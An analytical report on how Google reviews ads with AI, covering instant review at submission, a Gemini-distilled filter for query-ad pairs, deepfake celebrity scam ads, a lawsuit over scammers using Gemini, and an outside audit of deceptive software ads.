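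Class-RAG also has a library that people can edit, yet it lost as much accuracy as the fine-tuned model, probably because the model that makes its final decision had learned the old rule and kept applying it. Google's system also leaves the decision to a language model, so it could have the same problem if that model has learned an older version of the policy. Xiaohongshu designed both the winning system and the test, so an independent comparison might show a smaller difference.

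Updating the library also takes a lot of work. Xiaohongshu's library contained 40,000 cases, and if the policy change affected them at the same rate as the whole collection, about 8,000 needed new labels. Retrieval lets a company apply new decisions quickly, but experts still have to make them. Krause and Chang's method might reduce that work by finding the old cases closest to the new policy line for experts to review first.

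## Checking ads in milliseconds

Google may need days to teach its software a new rule, but it must make some decisions about individual ads in a fraction of a second. Two of its fast checks run at different times. Review at submission checks an ad when the advertiser saves it, before anyone can see it. A separate filter runs whenever someone searches, and checks whether an ad that has already passed review would be offensive next to that search.

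### Review at submission

Google used to queue each new ad for review, and Mir reports that a verdict could take many seconds or even minutes. For Responsive Search Ads, the review now takes milliseconds. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most new ads in this format as advertisers created them.

According to Google's *Faster ad creation with Real-Time Policy Reviews*, reviews that used to take over an hour now typically happen in real time. Google still tells advertisers that it reviews most ads within one business day. These accounts could all be true if software finished most reviews within minutes and people took hours over the rest. We can't tell how much time the change saved without average review times from before and after it.

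Real-Time Policy Reviews appear to be the instant review that Google mentions in its safety report, though Google doesn't explicitly connect the two. They check each headline and description for editorial mistakes while the advertiser types. If the boot shop writes "DRY FEET!!!", it gets a warning before it saves the ad. Saving the ad then triggers a policy decision. If the ad has no problems, it can run immediately. Otherwise, the advertiser sees a page with next steps, such as applying for a gambling certificate or appealing.

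Stefanov's *Our commitment to help you with policy compliance* describes an earlier tool that gave advertisers real-time feedback on certain violations. The bigger change is that Google can now also approve an ad immediately.

Google hasn't disclosed which model it uses for the decision, how accurate it is or how many ads still have to wait. Its description of Real-Time Policy Reviews doesn't mention Gemini. A large language model that writes out its reasoning usually takes seconds, so the instant check probably uses a smaller model or one that produces only a score. ALF, for comparison, takes 29 milliseconds to assess an advertiser.

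People can't review an ad in milliseconds, so software must make the instant decisions. In Marketing Mind's *We Stopped 99% Of Violating Ads Before They Were Served In 2025*, Sharma says Google either filters out a risky advertiser or sends it "through another series of defences". Doubtful ads presumably take longer to check.

### What a faster verdict changes

Accurate ad review matters much more to the public than fast review. Speed mostly helps honest advertisers, because new ads generally had to wait for approval before they could run. A search marketing director at L'Oréal told Google that the company's ads now go live as soon as it saves them.

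Google suspended 4 million accounts for scam-related activity, most of them before they had run any ads. Marketing Mind links these suspensions to the faster checks, but the link is weak because Google suspended 5 million scam-related accounts in 2024 and was already closing most suspended accounts before their first ad.

Instant verdicts could help scammers, who can use each rejection to write a better version. Testing 100 versions one after another takes about four days if each verdict takes an hour, and less than two minutes if it takes a second. Scammers could submit many versions at once, but then they couldn't use the verdict on one to write the next. Google limits what they can learn by giving only editorial feedback while the advertiser types, and repeated rejections could lead to suspension.

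The instant check also covers only the text of a Responsive Search Ad. An advertiser can supply up to 15 headlines and four descriptions, and Google shows up to three headlines and two descriptions at a time. That allows 15 × 14 × 13 × 4 × 3 = 32,760 full-length ads if different orders are counted separately. "Official Site" is a harmless headline for the boot shop, and "Renew Your Passport" could be harmless for a travel agency, but together they could impersonate a government. Google hasn't said whether the instant check considers such combinations.

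A scammer can also change the landing page after the ad passes, in which case Google has to catch the problem in a re-review.

### Whether it reached other formats

Google planned to extend instant review to Performance Max and Demand Gen campaigns during 2026. Performance Max campaigns use one set of text, images and videos across all of Google's services, while Demand Gen campaigns rely heavily on images and video. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Real-Time Policy Reviews* reported a target of the second half of the year.

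In late August, Google still listed only Responsive Search Ads as available. Google doesn't seem to have announced the expansion since then, though the rollout could have started unannounced. Images and videos take more computing power to analyze than a few lines of text, which may be why Google began with search ads.

Google also has a Gemini-based assistant for advertisers, called Ads Advisor. PPC Land's *Google Ads Advisor can now fix policy violations before campaigns go down* (2026) describes its new features. The assistant will scan an advertiser's account and website, explain a violation and check the fix before the advertiser appeals. Google promises to replace weeks of paperwork for some certificates with instant approvals, though an advertiser who gets a certificate this way still has to submit an ad for review.

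### An acceptable ad next to the wrong search

Google has published far more about its filter for search ads. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, give the example of an ad for a "Night Out Dress" that appears when someone searches for "dresses for 8-year-old graduation". The ad and the search are each fine on their own, but offensive together.

Review at submission can't prevent this, because nobody has made the search yet. Blocking the ad for every search would be a mistake, since plenty of adults want a dress for a night out. Google therefore has to judge the ad and the search together.

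It also has to catch a bad pair early. Some people click on a shocking ad out of curiosity, and the software that ranks ads may treat those clicks as a sign that the ad is relevant. It could then show the ad to more people, who click for the same reason.

Google put the filter between targeting and the auction. When someone searches for Halloween costumes, the filter checks the title and image of each matching ad against the search and drops any that would be offensive. In one example from the paper, Google's old filter let through an adult-themed latex mask for this search, and the new one replaced it with a harmless costume. The mask could still appear in searches for that kind of product.

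| | Review at submission | Query-ad filter |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | When an advertiser saves an ad | When someone searches |
| What it judges | The ad's text | The ad together with the search |
| What happens after a bad result | The ad can't run until the advertiser resolves the problem | The ad misses that auction |
| Model | Not disclosed | A small network trained on Gemini's labels |

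The filter handles about 100 billion query-ad pairs a day, or more than a million every second. Checking them all with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at its list price of $311 per million images, would cost about $31 million a day. Even a tenth of that price would come to more than $1 billion a year. A small Gemini model may now be cheap enough to check every new image once, but not to check every ad again for every search. Kumar and colleagues run their filter on about 100 ordinary processors and 10 of Google's own AI chips.

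### Finding pairs that almost never occur

The old filter was a small network that learned only from human labels and treated a search as an unordered collection of words. Its engineers found that the labels limited it more than its size did, because offensive pairs were rare and raters disagreed about many of them. Making the network deeper often made it more confident in its mistakes.

Kumar and colleagues first tried to get better labels. They showed raters a search with an ad's image and title, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They regularly tested the raters on clear-cut examples and kept only labels from raters who scored well. Experts then reviewed labels that looked wrong, such as an "offensive" label on a search-ad pair that an early model classified as harmless with high confidence, or the reverse.

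The pairs came from ads people had seen and ads Google's existing filters had rejected. Without the rejected ads, a new model might never learn to recognize the violations Google already catches.

Even so, the engineers had too few offensive examples, so they built a similarity graph, which links ads with similar images or landing pages. They then used label propagation, which Google also uses to review images, to spread the label "offensive" from known ads to closely linked ones. This can find a seller who reuses a photo with different text.

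In this system a copied label only helps choose which pairs to examine, and doesn't block anything itself. Suppose raters have judged the latex mask ad offensive for the search "halloween costumes", and the graph links it to another shop's ad with almost the same photo. The software can then look for searches that matched the other shop's ad, such as "masks for school play" and "adult latex mask". That ad is probably offensive for the first search and probably not for the second, so a model that learns from both pairs has to use the search as well as the photo.

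People labeled several thousand of these pairs. That was enough to train a large model that could already process language and images, but far too little to train a small one.

### A Gemini teacher and a small student

The solution was distillation, in which engineers train a small, fast model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher).

The teacher is a modified version of Gemini. A normal Gemini model writes text one piece at a time and processes each piece using only the ones before it. The engineers changed the model so that every part of the input can influence every other part. They also replaced the written answer with two probabilities, for "offensive" and "not offensive".

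They then fine-tuned the teacher on the human labels, using very large batches. If 1 example in 1,000 is offensive, a batch of 10,000 contains about ten offensive examples. A batch of 100 contains none about 90% of the time, so most adjustments to the model would be based only on harmless pairs.

The teacher also gets titles from the search results, which help it interpret short searches, for example by showing that an unfamiliar name belongs to a children's program. Another Gemini model captions the ad's image, a safety classifier scores the caption, and the teacher gets the score.

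Next, the teacher labeled billions of pairs, including millions that the engineers had found through the graph. The student learned only from these labels. It receives the search, the ad's title and an embedding of its image, but not the search results or the caption score. It can learn how the teacher labels searches that appear in the training data, but it might make mistakes on searches for a program released last week.

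Each extra layer in a network adds delay because it can't start until the previous one finishes. The engineers therefore widened the student by using two identical networks that run in parallel, and deepened it only as far as the time limit allowed.

Distillation is much older than Gemini. *DiPair* (2020) describes a version for comparing pairs of texts, such as searches and ad keywords. Scoring more than a trillion pairs with the large model would have taken years. According to *AGPO* (2026), which covers search ads at the Chinese retailer JD, distillation is now standard in the industry because large models are too slow for live searches. Distillation also limits performance, since a small model trained only on a large model's labels tends to learn the large model's mistakes.

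### What the live test found

Kumar and colleagues first compared the student with the old filter on pairs that people had labeled. The student's average precision across all levels of recall was more than double the old filter's. They don't publish the scores, so the improvement could be from 0.1 to over 0.2 or from 0.4 to over 0.8.

In a live experiment, Google served over 80% fewer offensive pairs with the student than with the old filter, while both wrongly removed the same share of acceptable pairs (the false positive rate). This makes the comparison fair, because any filter can stop more offensive pairs by removing more pairs overall.

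Both filters used the same kinds of information about each pair, so the improvement must have come from the network's training and design.

The result also lets us calculate a minimum for the student's recall. Google's yearly reports don't give enough information to do this for ad review as a whole. Suppose people would see 1,000 offensive pairs without a filter. The old filter let through at most 1,000, and the student let through less than a fifth as many as the old filter, so the student missed fewer than 200 and caught more than 80%. If the old filter caught half, the student caught more than 90%. These figures assume that the labels in the experiment were correct.

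The student removes about 1 in 10,000 offers, or candidate ads for a search. The rate is low because Google's other checks have already removed most bad ads. If each offer is one pair of a search and an ad, the student removes about 10 million pairs a day. Kumar and colleagues call the filter "high-precision" but don't give its precision. At 99% precision, about 100,000 of the pairs removed each day would be acceptable, and at 80%, about 2 million would be. For example, the filter could remove an ad for a nursing bra from a search for "baby shower gifts".

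The filter works best in English and the languages of Google's major markets. It also relies on earlier checks to stop most of the bad ads, and a major failure in those checks could overwhelm it. What people find offensive varies between cultures and changes over time, so Google has to keep paying for new human labels.

### One Gemini model grades another

A third model, rather than people, judged the pairs in the live experiment. It was a large version of Gemini that Kumar and colleagues call the Automated Evaluation Model. Gemini was therefore used both to label the student's training data and to evaluate the student.

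A practical reason for this is that, as with clickbait, people would have to check a huge number of random examples to find enough violations, and they lose concentration when almost everything they see is harmless.

But the experiment can't detect offensive pairs that both the teacher and the rater miss. Suppose the old filter let through 1,000 offensive pairs, and no Gemini model recognizes 300 of them, perhaps because they depend on new slang. The student learns to stop 80% of the other 700 and none of the 300.

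| | Old filter | Student | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive pairs the rater recognizes | 700 | 140 | 80% |
| Offensive pairs it doesn't recognize | 300 | 300 | 0% |
| All offensive pairs | 1,000 | 440 | 56% |

The rater would report an 80% reduction when the true figure was 56%.

Kumar and colleagues give two answers to this problem. The first is that the rater is larger than the teacher and has a different architecture, with one part that reads the pair and produces a label and another that writes an explanation. The engineers trained it on step-by-step reasoning from an even larger Gemini model. Learning to write explanations is supposed to stop it from relying on superficial patterns, such as treating every photo of a latex mask as offensive.

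This probably makes some shared mistakes less likely. But both models started as Gemini, so they may share gaps left by the same training data. If neither has seen a new slang term, a different architecture won't help them recognize it.

The written explanations are also weaker evidence than they look, because the rater's label and explanation come from separate parts of the model. The label doesn't depend on the finished explanation, so even a convincing explanation may not give the actual reason for the label.

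The engineers also collected difficult borderline pairs and compared the rater model's labels with those of individual experts. When the model and an expert disagreed, a panel of policy experts decided, and it sided with the model more often.

This is better evidence, because human experts can notice mistakes that all Gemini models make. But Kumar and colleagues don't report how many pairs the experts judged or how often the model won. It could have won 51% of the disagreements or 95%. The panel reviewed only cases where the model and the expert disagreed, so any mistakes they shared went unnoticed. The paper also doesn't explain whether the panel saw the model's written reasoning, which could have influenced the panel's decisions.

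The improvement on human-labeled pairs is the best evidence that the student is much better than the old filter, because those labels didn't come from the rater. The exact size of the reduction is less certain. Tencent had human experts recheck ads in its live test, and Google could do something similar at a reasonable cost. Experts could check a sample of the pairs the rater labeled offensive and a sample of those with the least certain ratings, instead of millions of random pairs. They would still need some random pairs to check for errors among the rater's confident ratings.

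Google also uses the teacher to monitor the student after launch by regularly rescoring samples of live traffic. This can show when the student has drifted from the teacher, but not when both are out of date. Google separately tracks the student's average score and retrains it on fresh data.

### What "Gemini-powered" can mean

When someone searches for Halloween costumes, the small student model filters out ads. Gemini labeled the model's training data beforehand.

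Google could reasonably call such a filter "Gemini-powered", since the student was trained entirely on a Gemini model's labels. But the student can't do most of what people associate with Gemini, such as reading a landing page, explaining its decision or following a newly written policy without retraining.

Sharma described Gemini to Marketing Mind as "an infrastructural construct in how we are operating". That description could cover both training smaller models and reviewing ads directly. Google's safety report credits Gemini without distinguishing between these uses, and it doesn't mention this filter.

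The report also doesn't say whether filtered pairs count toward the 8.3 billion ads that Google blocked or removed. At 10 million a day, the filter would remove about 3.7 billion pairs in a year, equal to 44% of that total. They probably don't count, because filtering a pair doesn't block the ad. If Google keeps the "Night Out Dress" ad away from 5,000 searches for children's clothes, it has filtered 5,000 pairs and blocked no ads. The ad might fit better among the 4.8 billion that Google restricted, since it can still run elsewhere. Google hasn't said whether it counts such ads as restricted.

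The 99% figure has the same problem. If the dress ad appears next to a search for children's clothes, someone has seen an offensive result, but this doesn't change the share of bad ads Google says it stopped in time unless Google then removes the ad.

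## Fake celebrity endorsements and scams made with AI

The query-ad filter screens for pairs that would offend people. A video in which Taylor Swift seems to offer money for groceries would offend few people, so Google needs another way to catch it.

404 Media's *Deepfaked Celebrity Ads Promoting Medicare Scams Run Rampant on YouTube* describes a playlist of more than 1,600 scam videos on YouTube in the winter of 2023–24, most of them uploaded within the previous three months. Many were deepfakes, which use AI to imitate a real person's face or voice. A fake Taylor Swift promised $6,400 to viewers who weren't on Medicare or Medicaid, the American public health insurance programs, and sent them to a website to claim it.

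Together the videos had more than 195 million views, or about 122,000 each, yet 1,600 ads would barely register in Google's yearly totals.

404 Media found that YouTube had taken down few of the videos, if any. YouTube deleted more than 1,000 after the article came out, according to The Tribune's *YouTube removes over 1,000 videos of celebrity AI scam ads*, so the removals apparently depended on a tip to journalists.

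### The new rule and the 700,000 suspensions

Lennox writes that Google set up a dedicated team when it noticed the campaign. The team studied how the scammers behaved and trained Google's software to find similar ads.

Google's *Update to Misrepresentation policy (March 2024)* (2024) forbids advertisers from getting money or information from people by impersonating a public figure, brand or organization, or by falsely implying their endorsement. Google treats violations as egregious and permanently bans the advertisers. It began enforcing the rule in March 2024, except in France, where enforcement began a month later.

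The rule doesn't mention AI, which makes it easier to enforce because Google has to establish only that an endorsement is false, not whether the scammer used a voice clone or a doctored photo.

A year later, Rodriguez (2025) reported in *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI* that the team had over 100 experts and that Google had permanently suspended more than 700,000 accounts. That is about 2% of all the accounts Google suspended in 2024, and about 7,000 per expert, so software must have made most of the decisions. Rodriguez says the suspensions led to a 90% drop in reports of this kind of scam ad.

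### Why a drop in reports is weak evidence

Someone has to see a fake ad, recognize it as fake and bother to report it before Google receives a report:

reports = times people see the ads × share who recognize the fake × share of those who report it

Reports can therefore fall much faster than the ads do. In this invented example, the fakes become more convincing and people lose interest in reporting them:

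| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times people see the ads | 100 million | 40 million | −60% |
| Share who recognize the fake | 20% | 10% | −50% |
| Share of those who report it | 1% | 0.5% | −50% |
| Reports | 200,000 | 20,000 | −90% |

Both changes are plausible. Voice clones have improved. The developer of atomic14 reported an ad twice and heard both times that it was fine, and a person with that experience may not report the next one. The people most at risk are also the least likely to report an ad, because they believe it.

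The drop in reports could also understate the drop in views. If publicity about deepfakes had doubled the share of people who recognize them, and nothing else about reporting had changed, a 90% drop in reports would mean a 95% drop in views.

Google doesn't say which months it compared. The wave peaked around the start of 2024, so some of the decline might have happened without any suspensions, for example if the scammers moved to another platform.

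Other figures are inconclusive. Google blocked or removed 206.5 million ads for misrepresentation in 2023 and 421.5 million in 2025, but that category includes many other kinds of deception. In December 2026, Courington wrote that Google had suspended "hundreds of thousands" of accounts for impersonating public figures since the 2024 rule change. Rodriguez had already reported more than 700,000 suspensions by April 2025. If Courington's phrase means fewer than a million, Google suspended fewer than 300,000 accounts in the next 20 months, and the monthly pace fell from over 50,000 to 15,000 at most. Perhaps fewer scammers now try this, which would support Google's account, or perhaps Google recognizes fewer of them. Courington may also have been imprecise.

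I think the number of fake endorsements probably fell a lot in 2024, since only a drastic change in reporting habits could by itself cause a 90% drop in reports. But we can't tell from the reports whether the number of ads fell by 60% or 95%.

Scammers continued to use fake celebrity endorsements. At the end of August 2024, Tom Hanks warned people on Instagram about ads that used his likeness to sell miracle cures. About six months later, according to MediaPost's *Deepfake Tom Hanks Diabetes Ad Still Running On YouTube*, a fake Hanks promoted a cure for type 2 diabetes in an ad shown partway through a video on a late-night talk show's official channel. Google replied that the ad was only a few days old and that its system had flagged it for review. Google suspended the account, removed its other ads and closed two YouTube channels.

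If Google is right about the dates, people still saw the ad even though the ban worked as designed. After a ban, anyone who has a copy of the video can still upload it from a new account. Google could catch the copy with software that matches new videos to known violations, as its image pipeline does for photos, if it had already labeled an earlier copy.

### People who aren't famous

At the April 2026 briefing, Sharma said that Google fights deepfakes of public figures by reviewing the ad, verifying the advertiser and detecting the impersonation. When asked about lesser-known people, Sharma answered, "We have an evolving corpus of public figures," according to Mir. "So I'll say — that's a maybe for now."

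Google hasn't explained how it uses this collection. Presumably software compares the faces and voices in an ad with stored examples of famous people. This method can't work for someone who isn't in the collection.

A face match alone can't show that a celebrity endorsement is fake. If a boot shop paid a famous climber to appear in its ad, the climber's face would match the stored examples just as it would in a deepfake. Google therefore needs other evidence, such as the advertiser's identity, to tell a real endorsement from a fake one.

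A scammer could also clone the voice of a family doctor with 2,000 patients and run an ad with it in the doctor's town. The software would find no match, and the patients probably trust their doctor on diabetes more than they trust Tom Hanks. The 2024 rule refers to public figures, brands and organizations, so it might not cover the ad, though Google's other rules against misrepresentation could. Google would have to rely on the kind of account evidence that ALF uses.

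According to Popular Science's *Beware the AI celebrity clones peddling bogus ‘free money’ on YouTube*, some of the videos in the playlist used no celebrity at all. This is another problem with the 90% figure, because if scammers replaced Swift with an unknown face, reports of fake celebrity endorsements would fall while the number of scam ads stayed the same.

YouTube has been developing a tool that finds deepfaked faces. MediaPost reports that YouTube began testing it with famous clients of a talent agency.

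### The lawsuit over Gemini

In its April 2026 post, Google says scammers use generative AI "to create deceptive ads at scale". In the Australian version, Google blames "third parties' generative AI tools", which suggests that its own tools aren't part of the problem. Sharma said at the briefing that Google builds its ad tools to follow its policies and tests whether people can subvert them.

Two months later, on 12 June 2026, Google sued a group it calls the Outsider Enterprise, which it says operates from China and used Gemini for scams. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026), this was Google's first lawsuit over the use of Gemini to scam American consumers.

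The case concerns text messages, not ads. The messages warn about a missed package or a compromised account and link to a fake website that collects passwords and card numbers, a type of fraud called phishing. Google alleges that the group sells software for running these campaigns, with more than 290 templates that imitate companies and government agencies, and that prices start at $88 a week.

*Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that members of the group encouraged each other to have Gemini write code for the websites, though the headline suggests that Gemini wrote the texts. The complaint includes screenshots of tutorials in which Gemini produces a page for redeeming gifts.

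Gemini might go along with this because many honest shops want a gift page, and the request alone doesn't reveal what the page is for. A chatbot that gets only a request for code has much less information than an ad review system that also has the advertiser's history. So the same family of models can help Google find scams and help scammers build them, and better judgment in ad review won't necessarily stop scammers from using the models.

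How much Gemini helped is less clear. CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses* dates the operation's start to July 2023, months before Google launched Gemini, and the ready-made templates don't require a chatbot. Google connects the group to 9,000 fake websites, but the published accounts don't specify how many contain code from Gemini. The business already worked without AI, though AI probably made it quicker to imitate a company that had no template.

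The case also gives rare data on how few people report scams. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* reports that the group sent 2.5 million messages to Android users in two weeks in May, and that users flagged 55,000 of them, or about 2%. The share could be quite different for video ads, but it is likely to be small and variable there too.

A federal judge in New York has since barred the group from using Gemini and other AI tools for text message scams, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. Google doesn't know the members' real names, so the order will be hard to enforce. The security expert Bruce Schneier wasn't sure the suit would have any effect (*Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini*, 2026). The FBI's operation against the group may matter more, because it seized thousands of web domains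 and those of the group's main servers.

### How much money people lose

Nobody seems to have published a figure for losses to scam ads made with AI. The closest independent figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which first reported AI-related fraud separately in its report on 2025.

| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
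| Complaints that refer to AI | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Investment fraud | – | $8.6 billion |
| Investment fraud with AI | – | $632 million |

PPC Land reports the totals and the AI complaints, IC3 reports the $8.6 billion, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the $632 million.

About 2% of the complaints involve AI, and they account for about 4% of the losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. Investment fraud, which tends to involve large sums, makes up 71% of the AI losses, compared with 41% of all losses, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes a scam more profitable.

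These numbers cover every way a scammer can reach someone, including phone calls, dating apps and email, and the FBI doesn't say how many cases began with an ad. The bureau also warns that the AI figures may be too low. A victim who never realized a voice was fake wouldn't mention AI. The figures might also include some complaints in which the scammer used no AI but sold a worthless "AI trading bot".

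Estimates of the losses in the Outsider case vary widely. The complaint gives no total, Google's post described the losses as "in the millions", and officials told reporters they were $1.9 billion. The officials' figure is more than twice the FBI's total for all AI-related complaints in 2025, though it covers a longer period and victims in 55 countries. It equals about $490 for each of the nearly 3.9 million stolen cards, so it may be an estimate based on the number of cards rather than a sum of reported losses.

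Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, published in June 2026, covers fraud more broadly. It cites a Nasdaq estimate of nearly $580 billion in fraud worldwide in 2025 and more than $11 billion in American losses to cryptocurrency scams. It lists four trends, and only the section on "AI cryptocurrency investments" discusses Google's enforcement against ads. That section describes fake giveaways and tutorials that trick people into running harmful code, but it doesn't explain what AI has to do with them.

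### Labels on ads made with AI

In July 2026 Google added a panel called "How this ad was made" to the menu beside ads on Search, YouTube and Discover, its feed of recommended articles and videos. The panel shows whether the ad was created or edited with AI. *Expanding AI transparency in ads* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Google fills it in automatically for ads made with its own AI tools.

Advertisers who use other companies' AI tools have to disclose this themselves. If a boot shop asks Google's image generator to put its boots on a mountain, the disclosure appears automatically. If it makes the picture with another company's tool, it has to use a new setting or add a label to the picture. According to Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026), laws in the European Union, India and New York require disclosure for certain AI-made or AI-edited material. Google added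 California, South Korea and Vietnam in November, according to *Google Ads Expands AI Content Label Disclosure* (Schwartz, 2026). Using the setting doesn't guarantee that an ad complies with these laws, so the shop is still responsible for checking.

Since 2023, Google has also required election advertisers to disclose synthetic or digitally altered content, which they now do by ticking a box in the campaign settings.

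Where local law requires it, a label can also appear on the ad itself, so people don't have to open a menu. In December, *Google AI Disclosure* (Schwartz, 2026) described a new version that reads "AI Disclosure: Ad created or edited with AI".

These labels help people who want to know whether a hotel's pool really looks the way it does in the ad. They do little against fraud, because a scammer who has cloned Tom Hanks's voice won't tick a box to say so. Honest advertisers will still be labeled for harmless images, like the boot shop's mountain. People who get used to seeing labels on AI-made ads might also trust an unlabeled deepfake more.

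Google could catch some of the scammers who don't declare their use of AI. It embeds an invisible signal called SynthID in the output of its generative tools, and Google's *AI Transparency in ads* says images and videos made with its ad tools also carry machine-readable information about their origin. Google could check for these marks when it reviews ads, although it hasn't said that it does, and scammers could avoid them by using another company's tools.

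Under the heading "Spot the signs of AI impersonation", Courington's December 2026 advice to holiday shoppers tells people to be careful when a prominent person in an ad creates false urgency, asks for payment upfront or promises a huge payout. People can spot these signs of a bad offer without a label, and they would be just as suspicious if the celebrity were real. This advice will therefore stay useful longer than advice to look for strange hands or badly synchronized lips, which will stop working as the fakes improve. Courington also suggests checking the person's verified social media profiles, which is good advice for an ad with Taylor Swift but may not help with one that imitates a family doctor.

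## Outside audits of ads that passed review

Some fake ads get through Google's review. Google doesn't publish an estimate of how many do, but anyone can look for them in the Ads Transparency Center. Researchers at New York University and Radboud University in the Netherlands spent a year building AdLens, a tool for doing this, and reported their results in 2026.

The researchers looked at ads for software, phone utilities and computer equipment that had run in at least one country of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Antipov (2026), in *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов*, a Russian news report on the study, writes that they collected 188,834 ads. They had 112,761 left after removing exact text duplicates.

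### How AdLens works

AdLens has two stages, much like the pipeline Google built for image ads. First, a small model called EmbeddingGemma ranks the ads by how closely they resemble known deceptive ones. Then two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, separately classify the suspicious ads, and a third, Gemma 4, decides when their results differ.

All of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The Chinese company Alibaba makes Qwen and Google makes the others, so Google's own models helped find ads that Google's review had approved.

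Suppose the collection contains these three ads:

- "Your phone has 40 viruses! Clean it now" closely resembles known scareware, which is advertising that frightens people into installing something. Both models flag it.
- "Scan your phone for viruses" also looks similar, because it uses many of the same words. Gemma 3 flags it and Qwen 3.5 doesn't, so Gemma 4 has to settle the matter.
- "Plan your next hike offline" resembles nothing on the list, and no language model ever sees it.

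A third judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first two. If each model is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the panel is right about 97% of the time. But Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 come from the same family. If Gemma 4 repeated all of Gemma 3's mistakes, the panel's verdict would always match Gemma 3's, so the panel would be no more accurate than Gemma 3 alone. The panel's actual accuracy is probably between these two extremes.

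The system is cheap to run. Ritik Roongta, one of the NYU researchers, told Help Net Security that the language models needed less than 12 hours on a graphics processor rented at $1.57 an hour, or under $19 in total. The team also paid $96 for an ordinary server. At the same processing cost per ad, checking 8.3 billion different ads would cost about $1.4 million. Google could easily afford that, so cost is a poor explanation for why these ads kept running.

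Google would need to be more careful than the researchers, though, because an honest business loses its ad when Google wrongly flags it. A mistake by AdLens only makes a list of suspicious ads slightly worse.

### The 3,842 ads it flagged

AdLens flagged three kinds of ads. The averages are calculated from the reported totals.

| Category | Ads | Impressions in Europe | Average per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
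| Scareware | 238 | over 16 million | about 67,000 |
| False claims | 3,346 | 89.9 million | about 27,000 |
| Hidden purpose or sponsor | 258 | at least 1.6 million | – |
| *Total* | *3,842* | *over 107 million* | – |

One of the scareware ads read, "Your phone has been severely damaged by 33 types of viruses." Another, in Polish, told Android users that their phones had caught 178 viruses from adult websites. Spider's Web's *Przepuścił 100 mln fałszywych reklam. Tak Google pomagał oszustom straszyć internautów* (2026) reports that the Polish ad received about 1.1 million impressions.

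Some ads falsely claimed that apps could recover photos deleted years ago or locate anyone from a phone number. Some ads in the smallest category were little more than a button marked "Continue". A French ad of this type had 1.6 million impressions, although nothing in it showed who made it or what it was for.

A few ads account for a large share of the views. The most popular ad with a false claim ran for more than two years and had 14.5 million impressions, 16% of the total for the 3,346 ads in its category. Catching it early would have prevented about as many impressions as catching 540 average ads.

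The 107 million impressions are about one for every four people in the area. Spider's Web points out that this doesn't mean 107 million people were cheated, because most people who see an ad don't click it, and not everyone who clicks installs the app or loses money.

One advertiser was behind 90 of the flagged ads. Its ads had more than a billion impressions in total, including impressions of ads AdLens didn't flag. An advertiser that large isn't a fraudster with a new account, and Google had plenty of its ads to examine. Google says its models now evaluate the advertiser as well as the ad, and an advertiser with 90 flagged ads is a good test of that claim.

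Some of the ads led to malware. The researchers checked landing pages against services that block dangerous websites. They found one page with links to TamperedChef, a campaign that uses fake PDF programs to steal passwords and other data. Another page belonged to IPIDEA, which Antipov describes as a large illegal network that routes internet traffic through other people's home connections. These cases are the strongest evidence in the study because they don't depend on how a language model classified an ad.

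### How reliable the count is

The flagged ads make up 3.4% of the 112,761 different texts. News coverage of the study doesn't give AdLens's precision or recall, and precision is especially important when the percentage is this small. If the language models had judged all 112,761 ads and every ad had been honest, a false alarm rate of 3.4% would have produced the same number of flagged ads.

The similarity search greatly reduces this problem because the language models judge only the ads it selects. If it selected 15,000 ads, 12,000 of them honest, the same false alarm rate would produce about 400 wrong flags. The headline of NYU Tandon's announcement, *Thousands of Deceptive Ads Evade Google's Safeguards, Study Finds*, would still be accurate if only 55% of the flags were right.

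The scareware count is probably the most reliable of the three. An ad can't scan a phone, so any virus count it gives must be made up, and a model can detect this from the text alone. False claims are harder to judge because the model needs information about the advertised product. For an app that promises to recover old photos, this includes what the app can do, such as whether it can search a backup. False claims make up 87% of the flagged ads, so the total depends mostly on these harder judgments.

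AdLens also misses ads. It can't find deception that doesn't resemble the examples it started with, a weakness Google's image pipeline shares. It works less well on ads without text and doesn't cover video. It also can't yet read Cyrillic or Arabic script in images, which rules out many ads in Bulgaria, for example.

Removing duplicates also affects the percentage, because about 40% of the collected ads were exact copies. Flagged ads would make up 2% of the full collection if each had appeared only once, and 6% if each had appeared three times on average. The 3.4% is best read as a rough sign that deceptive software ads are common enough for a small team to find thousands of them.

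Ad archives also have gaps. KommAustria, Austria's media regulator, studied fraudulent online ads and found that ads it had documented no longer appeared in later searches. An investigation of health ads, published on a Social Science Research Council website, found that the limited search tools in Google's archive prevented a full view of the campaigns. According to the investigation, networks of advertisers in Brazil and Vietnam run medical ads in the EU, and Google leaves it to them to follow European advertising standards.

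### What happened when people reported the ads

The researchers then reported more than 20 of the ads to Google, choosing them from ten groups of similar ads. They used the ordinary "Report this ad" button, and did so from an EU account because Google tells European users, but not American ones, what happened to their reports.

Google decided that most of the ads complied with its rules. It agreed that some others broke the rules, but a few of those were still visible a week later. It replied that it couldn't review one scareware ad, although the ad was in the public archive and still being shown.

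Google's archive also keeps ads that have stopped running, as European law requires, so an ad visible there may no longer be reaching anyone. New impressions show that an ad is still live.

Twenty-odd reports are too few for a precise rate. If Google had rejected 12 out of 20, the true rejection rate for ads like these could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The researchers also picked the ads, all of which had already passed Google's review at least once.

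Google may have been right to reject some of the reports, because AdLens's categories don't exactly match Google's policies and even Google's own experts disagree about borderline ads. But it is hard to explain most of the rejections this way. If 16 of 20 reported ads broke the rules and Google rejected 12 of the reports, at least eight rejections would be mistakes, since only four of the ads followed the rules.

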